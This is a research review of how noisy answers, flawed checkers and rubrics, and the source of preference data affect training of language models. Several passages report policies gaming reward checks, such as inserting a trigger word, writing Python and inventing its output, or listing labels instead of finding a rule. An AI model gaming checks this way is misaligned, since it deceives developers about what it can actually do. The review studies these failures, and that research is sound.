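The rate of wrong reference answers varies widely between datasets. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. It looked for errors only where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the stored answer, so it would have missed any that o3 shared. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) corrected 372 of 600 examples (62%) from BIRD, which pairs questions in plain English with database queries written by people.

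Models now write some references too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found a case in a benchmark of medical calculations where GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin when extracting a value from a patient's notes. A stored program for another calculation counted one item twice. A policy that did either calculation correctly would get a reward of 0 because its answer wouldn't match the reference.

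Developers often use a model to filter out suspect answers. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports considerable noise in NuminaMath, a large collection drawn partly from scanned and scraped web material. The AceReason team had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept the problem only if the majority answer matched the stored one. This removes many wrong answers, but it also removes correct answers to problems that R1 can't solve and keeps any wrong answer that R1 also gives.

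An error in one dataset can also spread to many others. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a method called ATLAS to trace the origins of 1.45 million problems in widely used RLVR datasets. They gave each problem's text a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and went through the datasets in order of release to find where each problem first appeared. For reworded problems, they searched by similarity of meaning and checked the matches by hand. Over 99% of the problems came from 20 original sources. Most of the datasets were variants of the same upstream collections, and later developers had reused a good deal of two sources without saying so.

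ATLAS measured copying, not wrong answers, so the number of errors the datasets inherited is unknown. Six datasets that store the same answer to a problem may all derive from one faulty scan, so their agreement doesn't confirm the answer. Merging them won't average the error out, and a correction to one won't reach the others, as happened with the copies of UltraFeedback. Without a record of sources, nobody can tell which datasets need the correction.

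Copying can also hide errors from evaluation. ATLAS found 36,148 training problems that closely match items in 14 mathematics benchmarks. If a training problem and the matching benchmark item have the same wrong answer, a policy that learns that answer will score higher on the benchmark.

### What checker errors do to training

Suppose a checker makes mistakes at random, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 30% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6. In general the gap is

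J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derived that random errors mainly slow learning while J is positive, stop it when J is zero, and make the policy worse when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise found the boundary at zero, as predicted. The kind of error also made some difference. With J at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

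Real checkers make systematic rather than random errors, and a policy can learn to avoid or exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding chosen errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When they made the checker reject correct answers that used a common formatting symbol, the policy stopped using the symbol and ended up performing about as well as it would have without the error.

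False positives were far more damaging. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy began its answers with the word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but improving earned it little extra reward, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy learned to write Python code and make up the output, since it couldn't run the code. The two words earned the same reward, so the error rate at the start of training would not have shown that "python" would lead to a habit that ruins arithmetic.

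A false positive does little harm if the policy can't learn to exploit it. In an experiment by Zhang (2026) that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete code tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. False negatives are more common with rule-based checkers and usually slow training and reduce accuracy somewhat, but false positives are more dangerous when the policy can learn to produce them.

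A wrong reference answer makes the checker reject the right answer and accept a particular wrong one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore separates wrong reference answers that the policy can produce from those it can't. Training reinforces the mistake if the policy sometimes produces the wrong reference answer, but if it never does, every sample earns 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

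Zhu and Kang tested wrong answers that the policy could produce, because they came from the starting model. Earlier work with the same data had found that training on these answers lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Zhu and Kang rechecked the answers and removed 16.4%, largely because they were actually correct. Training on the wrong answers to the remaining 12,769 problems left accuracy on three sets of mathematics benchmarks 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct answers. This was no better than rewarding the policy for putting anything in a box. Training on random whole numbers was worse and took the policy below its starting accuracy, possibly because GRPO exaggerates rare matches. If one sample in a group of 16 happens to match the random number, its advantage is 3.9.

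Five larger models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version of the 600 BIRD examples than on the original. This is the most direct evidence here of how much ordinary human errors reduce accuracy. A method designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not consistently help, probably because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

Correcting false negatives has produced smaller gains. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, this raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which they had built from problems with hard-to-check answers. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points. Those three also used a rule-based checker for evaluation, which would favour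 a policy that had learned to write answers in a form such a checker accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gained 2.3 points over six benchmarks with a similar method, which added about a quarter to the training time.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used one. Random rewards alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points but did little for Llama, so an experiment with the Qwen model could make bad labels look harmless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the benchmark in pretraining, since it can often complete the test problems from their opening words.

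Developers also can't rely on the training reward to reveal the checker's mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. They propose auditing some samples for actual correctness and using the results to adjust the training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, filtering the original dataset produced the highest training reward of any version, but no average gain on held-out tasks. So judging some fresh samples directly remains useful even where correctness is objective, although anyone competent can do it, not only whoever wrote the reference answer.

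### Steps that nobody checked

A sample that reaches the right answer gets a reward of 1 for its whole text, including any faulty reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer and faulty reasoning gives it 5% of the time by luck. On an easy problem, where the policy reasons soundly in 80% of samples, about 1% of the rewarded samples contain faulty reasoning. On a hard problem, where the policy reasons soundly in only 5% of samples, 49% of the rewarded samples do. If the hard problem is multiple choice with five options, and faulty reasoning therefore gives the right answer 20% of the time, the share rises to 79%.

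This may be why open questions make better training data. When Huang, Liu and colleagues converted multiple-choice problems into open ones, a small model's average score after training rose from 15.0 to 16.4 with one competition source and from 14.2 to 14.8 with another. These gains are modest and come from a few runs, but they are in the expected direction.

The clearest measured rate comes from logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi report that Helff and colleagues (2026) gave models examples and asked for a rule that explained them, but checked only whether the output labeled the examples correctly. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. These lists passed the check without any of the reasoning the task was supposed to teach.

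*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used decisions governed by rules written as code, so explanations could be checked exactly against the real grounds for each decision. A checker given only the decision ranked faithful and unfaithful explanations wrongly 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The rate of faulty reasoning behind correct answers is harder to establish for ordinary mathematics, because somebody has to judge the steps, and language models judge them poorly when they can see that the answer is right. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examined a metric that counts a solution only if a judging model also accepts its reasoning. It changed a number in the middle of each of 720 solutions and left the final answer alone. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. Two of the judges rejected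 far more solutions when the final answer was wrong. A low rate of faulty reasoning reported by such a judge is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

The obvious remedy, rewarding each step separately, has the same weakness. Tiwari and colleagues (2026), also described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, trained a policy against a model that scores steps, then rephrased the policy's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of what the policy had learned was a writing style.

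### When the thing written in advance is a rubric

Requests for medical advice or essays have no single right answer, so developers write a rubric for each prompt, a list of criteria for a good response. A judging model decides which criteria a sample meets, and the reward is usually the share of the available points the sample earns. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for urging immediate care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A sample that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7.

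A rubric's author has to guess which virtues and faults will matter in future samples, a problem that objective answers mostly avoid. The correct answer to a sum can be used to grade every future sample. But if the policy starts inventing drug doses, a sample can meet all three criteria above and earn full marks because nobody thought to write "does not invent a dose". There may have been no such responses to notice before training. Optimising against the rubric makes this gap more serious, since it rewards the policy for improving on the listed criteria but not for preserving anything else.

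Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarise, separated this problem from ordinary checker errors. With a weak judge on medical prompts, the share of newly credited criteria that the sample didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Better checking had fixed the scoring, but in those judges' view the policy had still become worse in ways that the rubric left out.

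Some of the missing information is available when the author writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on a health benchmark, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. A reference answer shows the author what a good response contains, but not how a future policy will go wrong.

For that, someone has to read the new samples. A developer could periodically compare fresh responses with older ones, ask a labeler which are better and why, and turn the reasons into new criteria. Some evidence suggests that fresh samples contain enough information for this to work. Wang and colleagues (2026) planted eight biases in rubric judges, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. An agent that audited the runs without seeing the judge flagged all six.

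But detecting a fault is easier than writing a criterion that removes it. Gupta and Joshi's review of rubric rewards has no experiment comparing a fixed rubric with an updated one. A fair comparison would need the same judge and the same number of samples in both runs, and a final evaluation by people who had seen neither rubric. Otherwise the updated rubric might do better only because its criteria had come to resemble the test.

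## Experiments comparing the policy's own outputs with other models' outputs

When no stored answer exists, developers still train on comparisons and have to choose whose outputs to compare. The experiments below vary which model wrote the outputs and use a judge model to label every pair. Because the labels don't come from people, the experiments are better evidence about the effect of authorship than about what people would have thought of the new outputs.

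### One loss, one set of labels, two sources of text

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Tang and colleagues. They took preference pairs from four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the original labels and used it to relabel every pair. For the rest of the experiment, they treated the labels from this gold reward model (strictly a preference model, since it reads both outputs together) as the ground truth in place of human judgement.

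Two kinds of run started from the relabeled pairs, each with a policy of 770 million parameters. The offline runs trained the policy on the pairs directly. For the online runs, Tang and colleagues first trained a smaller judge on the same pairs. The policy then wrote two new outputs to a prompt, the small judge picked the better one, and the policy trained on that label before writing its next batch. Both kinds of run used IPO, a relative of DPO with the loss

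loss = (implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected − 1/2)²

This loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is exactly one half, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With β at 0.1, the usual setting here, the gap reaches one half when training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected one's by about 148.

The starting model had trained on both outputs of every pair in all four datasets, so its outputs already resembled those in the datasets. The gold model scored each policy by comparing the policy's outputs with those of a fixed opponent, which had trained online on the gold model's own judgments. Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL distance from the starting model, because a policy that drifts further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal.

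Both the online and offline policies got better and then worse as they drifted from the starting model. At equal drift, the online policies generally won more often, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets. Their lead was large on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on the other two. Tang and colleagues pooled many settings for the offline runs and used only one for the online runs, so tuning doesn't explain the lead.

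### Why online training won

Online training might have an advantage because it produces a large and changing collection of outputs, which gives better coverage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, with the small judge's labels, and trained a fresh policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, although it had seen the same outputs and labels as the online policy. Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, with shuffled training coming close to the online result. Light shuffling did not reduce performance on any dataset, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

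The original outputs may simply have been poor. To test this, the researchers sampled pairs of outputs from a policy that had finished online training and had a high win rate, then labeled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. The theory behind IPO predicts that training will produce a better policy than the one that generated the data, but it assumes that every possible output can appear in the data. A finite sample from a specialised policy is far from meeting that assumption.

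The researchers also considered whether the offline policies had simply learned the preferences less well than the online ones. A policy trained this way can also serve as a classifier, since its implicit rewards can be used to rank any two outputs. The online policies wrote better outputs, even though they ranked slightly under half of the dataset's pairs correctly and the offline policies ranked 60–70% correctly. Accuracy was also nearly unrelated to win rate among the offline runs.

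A policy can rank a pair correctly without being likely to write either output. All the runs left the dataset's chosen outputs less probable than at the start. The drop was largest in the offline runs, where the rejected outputs lost even more probability, which is enough to lower the pairwise loss. The lost probability can move to outputs outside the data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of pairwise losses when coverage is limited.

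The result for shuffled pairs depends partly on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler method that only raises the probability of the chosen output. Online training still did better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, but shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online training on two of the three datasets tested. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly, and it's unclear whether it would close. Coverage therefore matters more in some settings than the first test suggested.

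Text close to the starting model's helped most reliably. In a final set of offline runs, the gold model labeled every pair, so only the source of the outputs varied. Pairs with one output from the starting model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from an early and a late online policy. The original dataset, whose text the starting model had learned to imitate, was also hard to beat. A wide difference in quality between the two outputs didn't help if both were far from what the starting model would write.

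### Guessed labels on more useful text

In the main comparison, the offline policy had the better labels because the gold model had evaluated both outputs in every pair. Only the small judge model evaluated the online policy's training pairs, and it predicted which output the gold model would prefer. Its predictions became less accurate as the policy's outputs drifted from the judge's training text. Even so, the online policy performed better when the gold model evaluated the two policies.

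One reason is that the small judge agreed with the gold model on the online run's outputs much more often than either policy did when used as a classifier. This fits well with the earlier suggestion in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that judging an output is easier to learn than writing one. The gold labels seem to have been more useful for training a judge, which could then label new outputs, than for training the policy directly.

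The other reason is that a label is more useful when the policy is likely to write the outputs being compared. If the small judge is wrong on one pair in five, at random, then by the earlier calculation its labels favour the better output 60% as strongly, on average, as perfect labels would. Those labels can still change the policy's behaviour more than perfect labels on outputs it rarely writes. The shuffled runs with IPO suggest that timing matters too, since an output that was typical of the policy early in training may be irrelevant to it later.

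However, the small judge had trained on text much like the starting model's, so its first guesses concerned familiar material. Online policies also got worse once they had drifted far enough, and Tang and colleagues think the judge's falling accuracy partly explains why. Their result shows that guessed labels on a policy's own outputs can beat true labels on other text for a while. It leaves open whether this would hold with a judge trained on very different text, and whether guessed labels are as good as true ones on the same outputs.

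### Policies that learn more from other models

If a policy writes badly, its judge can only choose between bad outputs, so the policy might learn more from other models' outputs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained five models with DPO on either their own samples or the answers in UltraFeedback, using PairRM to label both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the starting model's own answer to an UltraFeedback one.

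| Starting model | Before training | After UltraFeedback pairs | After own pairs | Own answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference training | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

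Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own samples as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own samples as from UltraFeedback. The other three ended up below their starting scores after training on their own samples. Pythia got worse with either source. I wouldn't put much weight on the small differences, because a win rate of 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of nearly 1 point.

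The best source of training data for Zephyr changed during training. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0 points, while a round on Zephyr's own samples instead added 12.5 points and brought it to 33.3%. Two rounds on its own samples brought it to only 19.2%.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy hasn't yet learned the judge's preferences and benefits from a wide variety of answers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it has roughly learned them and benefits from high-quality answers, which it can by then write itself.

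One experiment trained Zephyr on samples from Llama-3, which were better on average than UltraFeedback's answers but less varied. In a first round of training, the Llama-3 samples added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own samples (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback (12.7). In a second round, after one on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples. So better text helped more in the second round, even when another model had written it. But these sources differ in more than variety and quality, and Zephyr's own samples still did best in the second round, so it may also matter that the model wrote the samples itself.

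To find the boundary between the stages, Sun and colleagues take two of the policy's outputs and two of the dataset's for each prompt. PairRM compares each of the policy's outputs with each of the dataset's, making four comparisons. If the dataset's outputs win more often overall, the policy is in the first stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise it should train on its own samples.

Sun and colleagues justify this rule by comparing the policy's and the dataset's text distributions with an ideal distribution that gives higher probability to outputs the judge prefers. They assume that each source gives its own outputs a higher probability than the other source's outputs. Under this assumption, the policy agrees with the judge whenever the judge prefers the policy's output, so counting wins shows which source is closer to the ideal. In practice, the rule means training on whichever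 source's outputs the judge prefers more often.

Across the five models and three starting points for each, the rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although several of the differences were tiny. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. PairRM preferred Zephyr's answers to UltraFeedback's 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback added 8.5 points, while training on Zephyr's own samples added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues found Zephyr's answers slightly worse than UltraFeedback's in a length-controlled comparison, so the stage depends on how one measures quality.

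The rule failed more seriously with SLiC-HF, another pairwise method. Under the rule, Llama-3 was to train on its own samples after a round on UltraFeedback, and its win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. DPO caused no such collapse. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same policy can be in both stages at once, depending on the dataset and judge, so a "stage" describes how the policy compares with a particular dataset rather than how far its training has progressed.

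### Better text from an unfamiliar writer

UltraFeedback includes many answers from weak models, so experiments that use it may understate how useful other models' text can be. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger source, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each prompt, they sampled five answers from either Qwen or the policy, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

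Qwen's pairs worked much better than the policy's own for a version of Mistral-7B that had received only supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with the first-round result for Zephyr, but the two findings aren't fully independent, because Zephyr's starting model is also a supervised fine-tune of Mistral-7B.

The advantage disappeared for policies that had already been trained more extensively. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with its own pairs and 46.9% with Qwen's. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 68.4% and 65.8%, and for the smaller Gemma-2-2B they were almost equal. Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B both did slightly better with their own answers, even though ArmoRM had scored Qwen's higher.

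Qwen's text probably did worse because it was unfamiliar to the policy. To measure familiarity, Wang and colleagues divided the policy's probability for each token in an answer by the average probability it gives to tokens it samples itself, then averaged the results on a log scale. An answer typical of the policy scores about 1. Gemma-2-9B's own answers scored 0.91 and Qwen's scored 0.54. Strong sources also differed from each other, and neither familiarity nor strength obviously explains why. Pairs from Athene-70B brought Gemma only to 57.2%, while pairs from Llama-3.3-70B brought it to 65.9%.

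The InCo-DPO method has the strong model write only the first few words of an answer and the policy write the rest. In one example, the prompt asks for a specific event from the model's experience. The policy would have refused, but after Qwen's opening, "A few years ago", it told a detailed story, which ArmoRM scored higher. Openings of two to ten tokens worked best. With four-token openings, Gemma's answers scored almost as high as Qwen's and remained nearly as familiar to Gemma as answers it wrote entirely itself, at 0.90.

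Training on these answers brought Llama-3 to 50.6% and Gemma to 71.9%. Some of the gain over the policies' own samples may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for InCo-DPO but used recommended settings for the own-sample runs. The answers also mix the two sources. A strong model chose how they began, the policy wrote almost all of the text, and ArmoRM scored the result. Even so, the results suggest that much of the benefit of a stronger model can come from how it begins an answer.

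### Mixing the two sources

A dataset could include both familiar text and better text if they have different advantages. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a supervised-only version of Tülu 3 on UltraFeedback's pairs, on pairs of the policy's own outputs, or on an equal mixture of the two. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled all the pairs, and each run used the same number of pairs.

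Neither UltraFeedback's answers nor the model's own had a clear overall lead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama scored 27.9% with UltraFeedback's answers and 27.3% with its own, while Tülu scored 14.2% and 15.2%, respectively. Mixing the two sources did better, at 29.4% for Llama and 20.6% for Tülu. The mixture also beat Song and colleagues' method of adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, which scored 27.9% and 18.1%. Results were similar on a second prompt collection, HelpSteer2.

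The totals were similar, but the results differed by task. Llama's win rate was 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts when it was trained on its own samples rather than on UltraFeedback, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi conclude that a policy's own samples suit tasks with an objective answer, while other models' answers suit tasks where people's tastes vary.

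That is plausible, because an existing collection can show a policy several good ways to write a story, while the policy's own samples may all be similar. But the evidence is weak. With 80 prompts in a category, each win rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than the differences on open-ended tasks. The mathematics figures also come from a language model comparing answers, so they don't directly measure how many answers were correct.

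Variety alone didn't explain the mixture's success. Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's samples more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, or by asking for a different answer each time. Both methods lowered the quality of the samples, and neither improved on ordinary sampling. The mixture performed even better when they combined the policy's own pairs with only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs that had the highest total reward.

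### How much the chosen answer matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows the importance of quality most clearly. It ranked five existing answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with the same Skywork model and trained Tülu 3 on different pairs of them. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, changing the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer from the second-best to the worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

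Improving the chosen answer usually also widens the gap between the two answers, so the study tested these effects separately. Raising the quality of the chosen answers at roughly the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the win rate. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points. The changes in reward weren't equal in size, but quality still had a much larger effect per point of reward. Each point raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points when it improved the chosen answers and by less than 1 when it only widened the gap.

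The effect was much weaker on a test of school mathematics, where scores ranged only from about 79% to 81%. Improving the chosen answers may mostly have taught the policy to write responses that a language-model judge rates highly. Answer quality was probably also partly confounded with source, since a strong model wrote more of the best answers than of the worst.

Adding a little on-policy data helped most when the chosen answers in the other data were good. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen answers, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Using 20% gave no further improvement.

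### Repeating the cycle

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a mathematical explanation for why fresh samples can be more useful than old ones. They study a version of DPO that samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, gets them labeled, trains on them, and repeats with the new policy. The target is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective.

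How informative a batch is depends on coverage. Write C for how poorly the policy's samples cover the differences between outputs that matter for the target. C is large if those differences rarely appear in the samples and falls to 1 as the policy reaches the target. With n labeled pairs in the batch, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors,

(error after the round)² ≈ C(error before the round) / n

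If the first batch is large enough for the policy to learn from, it brings the policy closer to the target. The policy's next samples then have a lower C, so a batch of the same size leaves a smaller error. An offline learner that keeps sampling from the starting model has that model's C throughout training. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid this limitation, whatever loss it uses.

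To reach a final error of ε, offline learning needs at least about C/ε² pairs, where C is the starting model's value. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R limits how far the target can be from the starting model. With C at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, that is about 100,000 pairs offline and 3,900 on-policy.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the policy is linear and can represent the target, and that labels come from the true preferences. The last assumption matters most here. Kim and colleagues note that if a learned judge supplies the labels, the policy converges on the judge's preferences. Fresh samples then let the policy learn faster from the judge, including from its mistakes. For a related method that trains directly on reward-model scores, Kim and colleagues derive an error term for the reward model that extra rounds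 can't remove.

They also prove that if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set designed in advance, two rounds are enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on C. The fixed half covers differences that the policy's own samples might miss. Li and Khashabi's equal mixture is similar, but UltraFeedback wasn't designed to cover those differences. Designing a set that does would again require the missing list of relevant features.

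Two experiments support the theory, but they compare newer and older samples from the same line of models, not samples from unrelated models. In a summarization task, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy improved steadily over five rounds of new samples. A second policy, trained five times on the first round's samples, stopped improving early and then got slightly worse. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds. Training three times on the first round's samples raised the score to 41.3%, achieving about two-thirds of that gain.

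The on-policy runs also had more labels. Each round added new pairs labeled by a reward model, so the policy had trained on three times as many labeled pairs after three rounds, or five times as many after five. Some of its advantage may come from having more data rather than more recent data. A fairer control would have sampled all the pairs from the starting model at once.

Too many rounds can also make a policy worse. REBEL, another method that trains on reward scores, measures drift in each round from the previous policy instead of the original model. The effect of the reward therefore accumulates, and after enough perfect rounds the policy would give only the output the judge scores highest for each prompt. In the experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and was 42.9% by the fifth.

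### What accounts for the disagreements

The table gives the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points, from one stage of DPO on outputs from a single source. Gains are safer to compare than final scores because Llama-3-8B-Instruct's starting score ranged from 22.6% to 32.0% across the three papers that tested it.

| Starting model | Study | Judge | Source of others' text | Gain from others' text | Gain from own samples |
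|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sun and colleagues | PairRM | UltraFeedback | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | ArmoRM | Qwen2.5-72B | 24.3 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Wang and colleagues | ArmoRM | Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Li and Khashabi | Skywork | UltraFeedback | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference training | Sun and colleagues | PairRM | UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 5.6 |
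| Tülu 3 8B, supervised only | Li and Khashabi | Skywork | UltraFeedback | 5.7 | 6.7 |

The difference in quality between the policy's outputs and the alternative outputs explains many of the results. Zephyr, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote answers that scored lower on PairRM than UltraFeedback's, and they learned more from UltraFeedback. Llama-3's answers scored higher, and it learned more from its own. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the starting model had already learned to imitate the dataset, so it had little to gain from the dataset's quality, and the benefit of fresh samples was easier to see.

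A model's earlier post-training may also affect how well it can use another model's text. Qwen's answers were better than those of both the lightly post-trained Mistral and the heavily post-trained Gemma, but only Mistral clearly benefited more from Qwen's answers than from its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with little post-training is harmed less by the shift to another model's text. They didn't test this by varying the amount of post-training in one model, so Mistral's weaker answers could fully explain the result.

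How developers select the pairs can matter more than which model wrote them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 25.5 points from its own samples when ArmoRM picked the best and worst of five, but only 7.9 in Kim and colleagues' first round, when ArmoRM compared two. Other training settings also differed, but the result fits the finding that the chosen answer's quality matters most, since the best of five samples is usually better than the best of two. By comparison, switching from Llama-3's samples to Qwen's changed the gain by 1.2 points.

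The judge's effect is harder to isolate because none of these experiments kept the texts the same and changed only the judge, and none had people label the policy's fresh samples. A judge trained on answers like UltraFeedback's might label those more accurately than a new policy's outputs, which would make the policy's own text look less useful than it is. Only Tang and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy as the policy changed.

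This may be why Zephyr and Tülu 3 responded differently. Both started as supervised-only models at about 8% and trained on the same two kinds of pairs, but UltraFeedback more than doubled Zephyr's gain and slightly reduced Tülu's. The experiments used different judges, but the models' supervised training also differed, and the results don't separate the two effects.

Tang and colleagues' failure with pairs from a high-scoring policy is also unexplained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that better chosen answers helped even when the gap between the two answers was small, so a lack of contrast seems an incomplete explanation. The text in Tang and colleagues' pairs may have been too far from what a 770-million-parameter starting model would write, or IPO may respond differently from DPO. No policy in these experiments had more than 11 billion parameters, so it's unclear which of the differences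 would persist in much larger models.

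## Experiments in which a rule assigned the label

Two experiments from 2025 trained policies on pairs of answers that nobody had judged, and their results seem to conflict. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues kept the chosen answers from a safety dataset and marked each policy's own samples as worse. All six resulting policies complied with harmful requests more often than policies trained on the dataset's original pairs. Geng and colleagues marked a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on these labels did as well on general benchmarks as one trained on pairs that GPT-4o had scored.

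### Another writer's answer over the policy's own

Wang and colleagues trained six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model supervised training on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people compared answers from several Alpaca models. Then they ran DPO on the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, changing only where the answers came from and how the labels were assigned.

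To measure safety, they gave each policy 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as compliance. The table gives the compliance rates, with averages over all six policies.

| Training pairs | What set the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
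| Both answers from SafeRLHF | People | 27% | 41% | 26% |
| SafeRLHF's chosen answer over the policy's own | Rule | 64% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the policy's own | Rule | 56% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's answer over the policy's own | Rule | 50% | 68% | 55% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | Reward model | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Best and worst from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 30% | 39% | 22% |
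| Best and worst of the policy's own | Reward model | 16% | 29% | 14% |

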